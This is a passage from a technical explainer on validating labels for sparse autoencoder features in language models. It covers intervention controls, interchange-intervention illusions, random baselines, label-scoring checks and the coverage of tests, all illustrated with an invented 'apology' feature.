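### Editing an SAE feature without damaging the rest

Changing an SAE feature takes an extra step because the feature values *z* exist only in the SAE. The researcher has to translate any change in them back into the model's activation vector *h*.

The obvious method is to decode the edited values and put the result in place of *h*. But an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the part it leaves out as *e* = *h* − (*b* + *Dz*), and recommend adding it back after changing *z* to *z*′:

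$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z'-z)$$

The constant *b* and the error *e* cancel, so the activation changes only along the directions of the edited features.

Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 apologies and asks after each one whether the writer is apologising. The unedited model answers "yes" for 90. It answers "yes" for 78 when the researcher replaces *h* with the SAE's reconstruction, and for 70 when the researcher also sets the hypothetical "apology" feature to zero. The effect of zeroing the feature should be measured from 78, as a drop of 8, because the reconstruction alone accounts for the other 12.

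Comparing 78 with 70 also excludes the reconstruction error, but it measures the feature's effect in a model that the reconstruction has already disturbed. That effect may differ from the one in the intact model.

Keeping the error rules out only one alternative explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues list four kinds of control for others:

- **A null edit.** Leave *z* unchanged and run the whole procedure. The output should be exactly the same as without it, so any difference points to a mistake in the procedure.
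- **An edit of equal size.** Move *h* by the same distance in a random direction, or edit other features that are about as active. If the answers change as often, the effect is not specific to the chosen feature.
- **Naturally occurring values.** Set the feature to a value it takes on real text. The steering experiment on "reasoning" features, which used twice the maximum, shows how hard it is to interpret worse answers after an extreme edit.
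- **Off-target effects.** Check what should stay the same. If a researcher transfers Tokyo's country into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but give the same answers as before about its language and continent.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used an equal-size control in Gemma 2 2B. For each of four tasks, they selected features that were active at the end of nearly every prompt. They switched off the whole set at once, keeping the reconstruction error, and tested the model on examples it had previously got right. As a control, they switched off 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features fire. These are the results for a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features:

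| Task | Features switched off | Accuracy afterwards | Average accuracy with matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a pattern | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the answer assigned to certain trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule about made-up categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The controls show that removing a few random active features does not do the same damage. With a ReLU SAE, removing the selected features lowered accuracy on the copying task only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets. The selected features made a difference there too, but the model kept most of its accuracy without them.

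### A patch that works through an unused path

An intervention can produce the predicted answer even though the model doesn't normally use the edited direction. The network from the start of this section shows how. Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, and swap the values along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2:

| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
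| Base input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source input | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base input after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is what a successful intervention should give, but *h*₃, which normally carries the input to the output, still has its old value. The swap picks up the difference between the inputs from *h*₁, which is *disconnected* because no later computation uses it. It writes part of that difference into *h*₂, which is *dormant*, meaning that it is always zero on real inputs but can change the output if set to another value.

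An SAE feature could also pass an interchange test without playing any part in the model's usual calculation, if its encoder read mainly from a disconnected direction and its decoder wrote into a dormant one. It would pass input tests too, because it tracks the concept.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", which it works out from the order of the names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for the direction along which swapping activations best produces the desired answer. They applied it to the neurons of a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and to the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that later layers take as input.

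The table shows how far each swap moved the model's preference from the right name towards the wrong one. At 0%, the preference is unchanged. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Shift in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
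| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the layer had a larger effect than swapping the whole layer, which is suspicious. Most of the effect also vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. Removing that part should make no difference if the direction carries the name order in the normal way. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained. The researchers conclude that swaps there are less prone to the problem, which is reassuring because many SAEs are trained on the residual stream.

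Wu, Geiger and colleagues (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024) object that the direction in the layer switched only 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, so they see no success that could be illusory. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half still matters, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer and three such shifts would reverse it.

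Wu and colleagues also claim that removing the disconnected part would reject even *h*₃, the value that the small network actually uses. The remaining direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this direction has a length of about 0.45, and the formula for a swap requires a length of 1. They say that rescaling would make the shortfall larger, but with a length of 1 the output is exactly 5. The direction through *h*₁ and *h*₂ also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the check can't separate the two directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

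They argue more broadly that such a swap shows a real fact about how the network can compute, so "illusion" is the wrong word. That may be right, but a label that describes what the model uses on ordinary inputs needs evidence that the path is active on those inputs.

More recent work suggests that searches easily find unused paths if they exist. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) added paths to pretrained language models and kept these paths inactive on every benchmark prompt. On a task about gender, when the planted paths produced visible activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes worked mainly through them. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activations reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%. Because Liu planted the paths, these figures don't show how common such paths are in unmodified models. DAS optimises directly for the right answer, while an SAE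 learns to reconstruct activations, so an SAE feature chosen without looking at its effect on the output is probably less exposed to this problem.

Setting a feature to a value it takes in natural text reduces the risk of creating unnatural activations but doesn't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the range of activations that natural inputs of the intended class produce. For example, a value of 40 may be normal for the invented "apology" feature in an apology, yet never occur together with the other features of a weather report. Setting the feature to 40 in the weather report could activate a path in the model that no real text activates.

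### A backup path that hides a used feature

Removing a feature can also leave the output unchanged even though the model uses it. Suppose a model classifies a message as containing an apology whenever either of two features is active, and both are active on most apologies. Switching off one changes almost nothing because the other is enough, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

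In that example both features are active from the start. In other cases, a backup becomes active only after the edit. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, in which normally dormant later parts of a language model became active when the researchers removed an earlier part.

Switching off several features together can reveal redundancy among them, if the researcher includes the right ones. The joint test by Hoang and colleagues shows that the sets of features they switched off matter to the tasks, but not that every feature in a set does. Since large SAEs often divide a concept among many features, finding no effect from switching off just one is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

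In the example with two features, switching one of them off in an apology changes nothing, but switching it on in a message without an apology would change the answer to yes. A researcher should therefore run interchange interventions in both directions, from apologies to other messages and back.

### Features for concepts and features for functions

In the year task, the predicted answer changes with the source input. A simpler approach is to predict that a feature promotes the same words wherever it is active. For example, an "apology" feature would always make "forgive" more likely. Hoang and colleagues tested how often SAE features have such a fixed effect.

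They distinguish *value-like* features, which are tied to stable information such as the fact that Paris is in France, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying an earlier word. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require the model to promote different words, so a copying feature should have a different effect in each case.

To compare these effects, they removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts. They recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed in each context, then checked whether the changes pointed in a common direction.

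The pointer-like features were those selected for the four tasks above, across three kinds of SAE. Of 239 cases, only three had effects in a single direction, three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the patterns. The value-like features came from the task about cities and countries. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of those with enough data showed some simpler structure, but only 25 of 10,632 had effects in a single direction.

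The results come from one layer of one fairly small model, and many features had no clear pattern. Still, they are a good reason not to reject a label just because the feature's effect on the next word varies. An interchange intervention avoids that mistake because the researcher works out the expected answer separately for each pair of inputs.

The pointer-like features were active on at least 90% of the examples in their task, whatever words those examples contained. A label writer who looked only for a shared subject in the activating texts could easily miss that these features help with copying.

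### Whether the effect depends on the training run

An SAE starts training from random values set by a seed, and different seeds produce different sets of features. If a feature's effect appears in only one SAE, it may come from that training run more than from the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

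Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and matched their features one to one by direction. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared how each removal changed the image model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four other SAEs, of 640 |
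|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, or when the second SAE had random directions, so chance can't explain the passes. But in the first setting, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed. Two features can write in nearly the same direction and still have different effects if they are active on different parts of an image.

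To check whether the second SAE had split the feature into several, Li replaced the single match with a combination of up to eight features, and separately with a weighted mixture of all of them. In the third setting, the number of passes rose only from 1,790 with the single match to 1,795 with the combination and 1,852 with the mixture.

The experiment used only images, so the rates may be quite different for language models. It also doesn't show whether matched features should have the same label, because too few of them could be named from the annotated objects. A researcher who trains a new SAE should repeat both the input tests and the interventions for the invented "apology" feature, even if the new SAE contains a feature with almost the same direction.

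### What interventions add for unusual inputs

If the invented feature fires on an unusual apology, an input test counts that as a success, but the test doesn't show whether the model itself treats the text as an apology. To find out, the researcher can ask the model whether the writer is apologising, using "You deserved better from me, and I should have told you the truth" as the base input. The source is a similar sentence without an apology, such as "You heard better from her, and she must have told you the truth".

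| Feature on the unusual apology | Model's answer | Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | yes | no | the model treats the text as an apology, at least partly through this feature |
| fires | yes | yes | the model doesn't use the feature here, or a backup path replaces it |
| fires | no | no | the feature encodes the apology, but the model doesn't act on it in this task |
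| silent | yes | no swap needed | the model recognises the apology by other means, and the feature misses it |
| silent | no | no swap needed | the model may not recognise the apology at all |

The first explanation still needs the controls, since a large enough disturbance could also turn a yes into a no.

False alarms can be tested in the same way. If the feature fires on "The house was in a sorry state" but the model correctly answers that nobody is apologising, the firing alone isn't enough to make the model treat the sentence as an apology. The error may then have little effect on the model's output, but it would still set off an alarm that reads the feature directly.

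Each result holds only for the inputs and the task the researcher tried. Even if swaps work on 50 pairs of English emails, the model may handle a German apology or an apology in a code comment through other features. It may also use the feature to answer a direct question about apologies but not to choose the tone of its next reply. The researcher needs to test separate pairs for each unusual form, and try a second task, before claiming that the model uses the feature to recognise apologies in general.

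## Checking the tests and deciding what to do with the label

A test can pass a wrong label because it is too easy, or fail a right one because it is badly built. To find out how often a test makes these mistakes, a researcher can run it on controls, cases where the correct verdict is known in advance.

### Controls with a known answer

A positive control pairs a feature with a label that is known to be right, so the test should accept the label. The easiest controls to find are features whose labels describe something a program can detect, such as "Cyrillic letters" or "words that start with *un-*". Dugan and colleagues found some when they turned labels into regular expressions. If a test rejects such a label, the problem is probably in the threshold, the token rule or the test sentences.

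No simple program can decide whether a sentence is an apology, so a positive control for that label needs human readers. The researcher can ask several readers whether each test sentence contains an apology, count a majority "yes" as a firing, and run the test on those verdicts in place of the feature's activations. These readers must be different people from those who supplied the correct answers, or the control will pass automatically. The study of "reasoning" features had no such control.

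A negative control uses a label that is known to be wrong, and the simplest way to get one is to shuffle labels between features. If *r* of *N* shuffled labels score at least as high on a feature as its own label does, the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p=\frac{r+1}{N+1}$$

With 99 shuffled labels and none scoring as high, *p* is 0.01. But "apology" would easily beat "Python bug" on a feature that fires on "sorry", so this result shows only that the label carries some information. Wrong labels that nearly fit are more demanding. For the vase grid, the controls could include these:

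| What takes the feature's place (invented) | Label | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a program that fires on "sorry" | the word "sorry" | pass |
| the same program | apology | fail |
| a majority of readers asked about apologies | apology | pass |
| the same readers | regret or sympathy | fail |

The second row matters most. In the ordinary text described earlier, 48 of 50 apologies and 1 of 50 other texts contain "sorry", so the program would classify 97 of 100 texts correctly. It would therefore pass as an apology detector in a test that used only such text, so a real feature passing the same test would be little evidence that the feature tracks apologies.

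### Which scores notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues ran positive and negative controls together. They used neurons whose concept they knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored each neuron with its correct label and with wrong ones, then measured how consistently the correct labels ranked above the wrong ones. This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

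The table shows these results alongside those from their two checks with altered labels, which remove half of a label's cases or add an equal number of wrong ones. The middle columns give the share of neurons for which the score fell, as it should.

| Score | Falls when half the cases are removed | Falls when wrong cases are added | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
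| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Share of firings that the label covers | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The first and last rows use the same formula, so their whole difference comes from the choice of inputs. For the last row, the researchers drew 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, doubling its cases adds errors to another 1% of inputs, and 25 random inputs will include none of them about 78% of the time.

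Sensitivity ranked labels almost as well as F1 did, even though it usually failed to detect labels that had become too narrow. It probably did well because most of the wrong labels in the ranking named quite different concepts. A researcher who used only shuffled labels as negative controls could therefore wrongly conclude that a sensitivity test is enough.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

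Another kind of control keeps the test and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder's feature directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
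- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions, which determine what each feature responds to, stay random. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

According to the abstract, these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values changes one fact and leaves others alone. The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs show that the headline figures come from different baselines:

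| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across the models and layers in the appendix, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons. But the gaps were often small, so a good score on either measure is weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

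For labels, the choice of baseline matters even more. A label such as "apology" describes when a feature fires, and the encoder determines that. Both decoder baselines learn their encoders freely, so it isn't surprising that their features have good labels. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If *r* is a direction's random start and *u* is any direction at right angles to it, training can reach

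$$w=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

which keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with *r* but also has a similarity of 0.6 with *u*.

The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest random baseline for a label. About 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7. For the trained SAE, the share must be at least two thirds, because its scores average 0.90 and none exceeds 1. Training clearly helped, but a score of 0.7 for one feature isn't impressive if almost a third of random directions exceed it. These shares are approximate because the label scores come from a single training run and 200 features per SAE.

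Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, as a positive control. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. Real activations may behave differently, but this suggests that a rare concept may have no SAE feature of its own, in which case no choice of label will help.

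### Untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. In many settings the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models.

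The researchers also ran a trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so the same word had a different vector each time. Label scores then fell to near chance. This suggests that the random models scored high because even a random network usually starts from the same vector whenever a word appears, which lets an SAE find features that respond to single words.

One feature from a random version of the largest model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Because this version of the model was random, it had learned no concepts, including authority.

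Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two kinds of model. Let *pₜ* be the share of a feature's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token *t*. The entropy of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random ones. It was also high in the noise control, where labels were poor, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature tracks an abstract concept. Trained models differed in that some of their features had both high entropy and good label scores.

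For the invented "apology" feature, entropy is a quick first check, because a value near zero would favour a label that names a word. An untrained model can also serve as a control for the vase grid. The researcher finds the feature in that model that best separates ordinary apologies from other text and runs the grid on it. The feature should fail, because an untrained model has not learned what an apology is. If it passes, the grid probably contains a cue that the researcher has overlooked.

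### One label for several features

A label can also be true of a feature without identifying it. The 722 features that McCann reanalysed share only 235 distinct labels. If *nₐ* features have label *a* and there are *N* features in total, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a label is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

This is about the same as not knowing which of seven equally likely features the label refers to.

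Two features can correctly share a label. For example, features in different layers can both respond to plural nouns, and 60 of the 106 labels that occurred more than once occurred in at least two layers. Sharing is a problem when someone writes about "the plural nouns feature" as if there were only one, or when the features fire on different texts and the label doesn't describe the difference.

McCann proposes a discrimination score for the second problem:

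1. Find the features that fire on the most similar set of texts to the feature being tested.
2. For each of these neighbours, collect texts on which only the tested feature fires and texts on which only the neighbour fires.
3. Give a language model the tested feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
4. Count how often it rates the tested feature's text above the neighbour's.

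A score near 0.5 means the label doesn't distinguish the feature from its neighbours. McCann has not run this test, which would take about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary detection score. He also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This takes almost no extra computation, but it is easy to defeat because adding one meaningless word would make a label unique and restore its full score.

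McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often as these human-written ones, which average three words. This is uncertain because the machine-written labels that Heap and colleagues print are often whole sentences. Such labels may repeat word for word less often, even if their meanings overlap.

### Choosing what to do after a failure

Once the controls show that the test works, a failure counts against the label, and the pattern of errors suggests what to do next.

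| Pattern of errors | Decision |
|---|---|
| The misses have something in common, and there are few false alarms | narrow the label |
| The false alarms have something in common, and there are few misses | widen the label |
| There are many of both, and a rival label predicts most of them | replace the label |
| Other features fire on the missed inputs | describe a group of features |
| No pattern holds up on new inputs | withdraw the label |

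Oikarinen and colleagues give examples of the first two decisions. If a neuron labelled "bird" fires only on birds in flight, the label should become "flying bird". If a neuron labelled "black cat" fires on all cats, it should become "cat". Sometimes a wider label has to be a list, such as "water or river". A list that grows with every round of testing suggests the feature has no simple description.

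When a feature misses some examples of the concept in its label, the researcher may need to narrow the label, group the feature with others, or do both. Suppose the invented feature fires on personal apologies but not on company apologies, while a second feature does the reverse. The researcher can narrow both labels and describe the two features together as a group for "apology".

Adding features to a group catches more instances, but it also brings in more false alarms. If three features each fire on 40% of apologies and 5% of other sentences, independently of one another, at least one of them fires on

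$$1-0.6^3\approx 78\%\ \text{of apologies}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.95^3\approx 14\%\ \text{of other sentences}$$

The group therefore has to meet the same pass marks as a single feature. It also needs a random baseline, because a large SAE has many features to choose from. When Korznikov and colleagues trained probes on the best five features for each concept, the frozen encoder reached an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing.

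A researcher who withdraws a label can still keep the feature, with its number, its examples and a record of the failed labels so that the next person doesn't propose them again. The researcher can also withdraw a label from one use only. For instance, "apology" might remain as a search term for browsing features after the researcher has ruled it out for counting apologies.

### Testing the revised label for "apology"

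A revised label needs new counterexamples. A researcher would need them, for example, after changing "apology" to "the word *sorry*, mostly in apologies" in response to the vase grid, where the feature fired on 96% of apologies with "sorry" and 82% of other sentences with it.

The word "mostly" can mean two things. It could mean that most of the feature's firings on "sorry" occur in apologies. In the ordinary text described earlier, about 98% of them do, but 98% of the sentences containing "sorry" are apologies anyway, so this claim describes how people use the word and adds nothing about the feature. "Mostly" could also mean that the feature is more likely to fire on "sorry" when somebody is apologising. This is a claim about the feature, and a difference of 14 percentage points on 50 seeds is only modest evidence for it.

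The researcher tests the second meaning with new sentences that have nothing to do with vases, because close copies of the old sentences would repeat the old results. The new set also includes the word "forgive", because the language-model search had found it as another cue.

| New sentences (invented) | Feature fires on |
|---|---|
| "sorry" in an apology | 94 of 100 |
| "sorry" outside an apology | 90 of 100 |
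| "forgive" outside an apology | 61 of 100 |
| apology with neither word | 3 of 100 |

The difference between the first two rows is now 4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, so there is no good evidence for "mostly in apologies". The third row shows that the label also leaves out "forgive". A better label would be "the word *sorry* and, less reliably, *forgive*".

The researcher has revised the label a second time in response to test results, so the new version needs a new set of test sentences. Each time a revised label is tested on the same set, it gets another chance to pass by luck, just as reporting the best of ten search rounds gives ten chances at a lucky result. The simplest protection is to set aside a final set of sentences before the first test and use it once, on the last version of the label.

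### Grading the evidence

The invented feature shows why a grade on the scale from Lamsiyah and colleagues has to appear together with the result:

| Grade | Evidence required | Result for "apology" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | selected examples that activate the feature | all top examples are apologies |
| Moderate | correct predictions on unseen positives and negatives | right on about 95 of 100 ordinary texts |
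| Stronger | tests with hard negatives and counterexamples, and a description that separates the feature from similar ones | right on only 59% of the vase grid |

The wrong label did well at the first two grades of evidence. The label about authority from the random Pythia model also fitted a feature's top examples well enough for a language model to propose it. Moderate evidence is therefore enough to predict how a feature behaves on ordinary text, but choosing between "apology" and "the word *sorry*" requires stronger evidence.

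These grades apply only to the claim that the label describes when the feature fires. Other claims are graded differently. An intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence that the model uses the feature, and the evidence is stronger if the study also controls for reconstruction error and tests alternative pathways. Good performance on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline such as a probe on the model's activations, is moderate evidence that the feature works as a detector.

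The same scales help in reading a system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests of a new model. Suppose a card states that a feature labelled "deception" did not fire during an evaluation, and supports the label with a list of top examples. The list is weak evidence for the label, and even weaker evidence that no deception took place, because top examples only show texts on which the feature fired. To support the claim that no deception took place, the developer would need to report the feature's sensitivity, at the threshold used in the evaluation, to deception that people had identified without using the feature, including deception without the usual cues.

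## How much of the space of unusual inputs the tests can cover

The invented feature that responds to "sorry" and "forgive" failed as a detector of apologies. Suppose another feature in the same SAE, also labelled "apology", passes every part of the specification. A researcher still has to work out the tests' coverage, meaning the part of a stated set or distribution of inputs about which they give evidence. One line of arithmetic gives the coverage for ordinary emails, but the coverage for unusual inputs depends mostly on whether the remaining failures have a few simple causes.

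### What a sample without failures can show

Suppose the new feature fires on all 300 apologies in a random sample from customer emails. The calculation used earlier for ten hits out of ten also gives the highest miss rate *p* that is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with *n* independent apologies and no miss:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Testing 300 apologies without a miss puts an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate, and testing 3,000 without a miss lowers that limit to 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million apologies without a miss. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

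Showing that false alarms are rare takes much less work than showing that misses are rare. To show that false alarms occur in fewer than one sentence in a million, the researcher can run the feature on 3 million sentences and read only those on which it fires. If one sentence in 100 is an apology, that means reading about 30,000 sentences, which takes 83 hours at ten seconds each. To show that the feature misses fewer than one apology in a million, the researcher needs 3 million apologies found without using the feature, which means searching about 300 million sentences at the same frequency.

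Both limits hold only for the population the researcher sampled. Suppose 0.5% of the apologies in customer emails are in code comments, and the feature misses all of them. Its miss rate is then at least 0.5%, which is within the limit, and a sample of 300 apologies has a 22% chance of including none from code comments. If the company later uses the feature on code reviews, where half of the apologies are in code comments, it will miss at least half of the apologies.

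In general, if no apology is more than *c* times as common in the new population as in the old one, the miss rate can be at most *c* times as high. In the example, apologies in code comments became 100 times as common, so a 1% limit on the miss rate would rise to 100%, which rules nothing out. A limit of one in a million would rise to one in 10,000. Very low miss rates can therefore matter even to someone who would tolerate a 1% miss rate in ordinary emails.

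### Testing combinations of attributes

A researcher can reach unusual inputs on purpose by listing the ways apologies vary and combining them. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the apology contains spelling mistakes or is in a code comment, make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing every pair of attributes takes far fewer sentences, because each sentence tests many pairs.

A set of tests in which every pair of attributes takes all four combinations of values (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) is called a pairwise covering array. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum. For *k* attributes, it is the smallest *n* for which

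$$\binom{n-1}{\lceil n/2\rceil}\ \ge\ k$$

Seven tests can cover at most 15 attributes and eight can cover up to 35, so 20 attributes need eight. The *Covering arrays* section of the manual for SageMath, a free mathematics program, includes a worked example that builds and checks an array of this size.

In the first test, every attribute is "no". In the other seven, each attribute is "yes" exactly four times, and no two attributes are "yes" in the same four tests. Any two attributes are therefore both "yes" at least once, because two sets of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. Each is also "yes" at least once when the other is "no", because their sets of four differ. Both are "no" in the first test.

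A smaller array shows what pairwise tests leave out. These four invented apologies cover every pair of three attributes:

| Apology (invented) | Lacks "sorry" | Misspelled | Code comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry I broke the login page. | no | no | no |
| `# I'm sorry I brok the lgoin page.` | no | yes | yes |
| `# Forgive me, I broke the login page.` | yes | no | yes |
| Forgive me, I brok the lgoin page. | yes | yes | no |

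A feature could fire on all four test inputs and still miss `# Forgive me, I brok the lgoin page.`, which has all three attributes. Lawrence and colleagues report that covering every combination of three attributes takes 15 tests for 12 attributes, so the eight tests for 20 attributes must also leave some combinations out.

Software engineers accept such gaps because most software failures depend on only a few conditions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that in the institute's studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two parameters caused most failures and almost none needed more than six. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40% of failures, and two values together caused another 30%. NIST therefore recommends testing every combination of values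 for any four to six parameters, and calls this "effectively exhaustive".

If failures of the "apology" feature also need at most six attributes, the number of combinations isn't a serious obstacle. When a researcher sets all 20 attributes at random, a given combination of six values appears in one test in 64 on average, so 191 tests have a 95% chance of including it. Random emails are far less efficient, because if six unusual attributes each occur independently in 1% of apologies, all six occur together in one apology in a trillion.

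But all of the eight pairwise tests except the first combine about 11 attributes each, and readers may no longer recognise such texts as apologies. Like minimal pairs, the method also tests only what somebody thought to vary.

### Whether failures need only a few conditions

*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, notes that this kind of testing depends on the assumption that most failures involve few factors. That assumption is natural for ordinary programs, which often check a few explicit conditions, but less so for a neural network, which combines thousands of numbers at every step.

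In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) examined whether small sets of edit combinations are enough to test models that answer questions about pictures. They took 1,500 questions and applied five kinds of image edit, such as blur, and five kinds of text edit, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations of an image edit and a text edit per question, plus 40 edits that changed only the picture or only the question. They ran all of them on four models so they could check what a smaller set would have missed.

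For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed all 40 single edits failed under at least one combination of edits. In one example, a slight blur and a few confused characters each left the correct answer, "black", unchanged, but together they changed it to "brown".

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations of four factors: the kind and strength of the image edit, and the kind and strength of the text edit. The pairwise arrays included every pair of values for any two factors.

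| How they chose the 25 combinations | Share of the affected Qwen questions found |
|---|---|
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53–57% |
| Strongest edits first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had caused most failures in other models | about 80% |

Pairwise coverage therefore missed almost half of the vulnerable questions. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an affected question failed on average on no more than about nine of its 400 combinations, and 25 tests could easily miss them all. The failures are unlikely to be due to chance, because about 90% of them recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests.

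The models are fairly small, and the tests concern their answers, not SAE features. Still, the results give reason to doubt that pairwise tests are enough for neural networks. They also show that patterns of failure can carry over from one model to another. For the "apology" feature, the researcher could start with combinations that have already caused misses in other features.

### The cost of testing a whole dictionary

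Ma and colleagues report that their search for counterexamples took about two hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, for each group of at most 20 features. For an SAE with 16,384 features, the cost would be

$$\frac{16{,}384}{20}\times 2\ \approx\ 1{,}640\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

or 68 days on a single GPU. A company could afford that. At the same rate, the SAE with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 3.4 million GPU-hours, or nearly 400 years on one GPU.

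The tests would probably take more time and money than the GPU estimate. Ma and colleagues stopped a search once it had found enough counterexamples, but a search on a feature with a good label would run all ten rounds. The estimate also leaves out the fees for the search model and the work of checking its texts. If a person read 100 texts per feature at ten seconds each, checking the smaller dictionary would take about 4,600 hours, more than two years of full-time work.

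Testing a random sample of 300 features would take about 30 GPU-hours and estimate, to within 6 percentage points, the share of labels that fail. The estimate is useful for comparing dictionaries, but it leaves the other 16,084 labels unchecked. Someone who relies on a few features, for instance in a monitor, benefits more from testing those thoroughly.

### Estimating how many kinds of failure nobody has found

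Searches also give a rough estimate of what they missed. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch is roughly the share of the whole population that they caught the first time.

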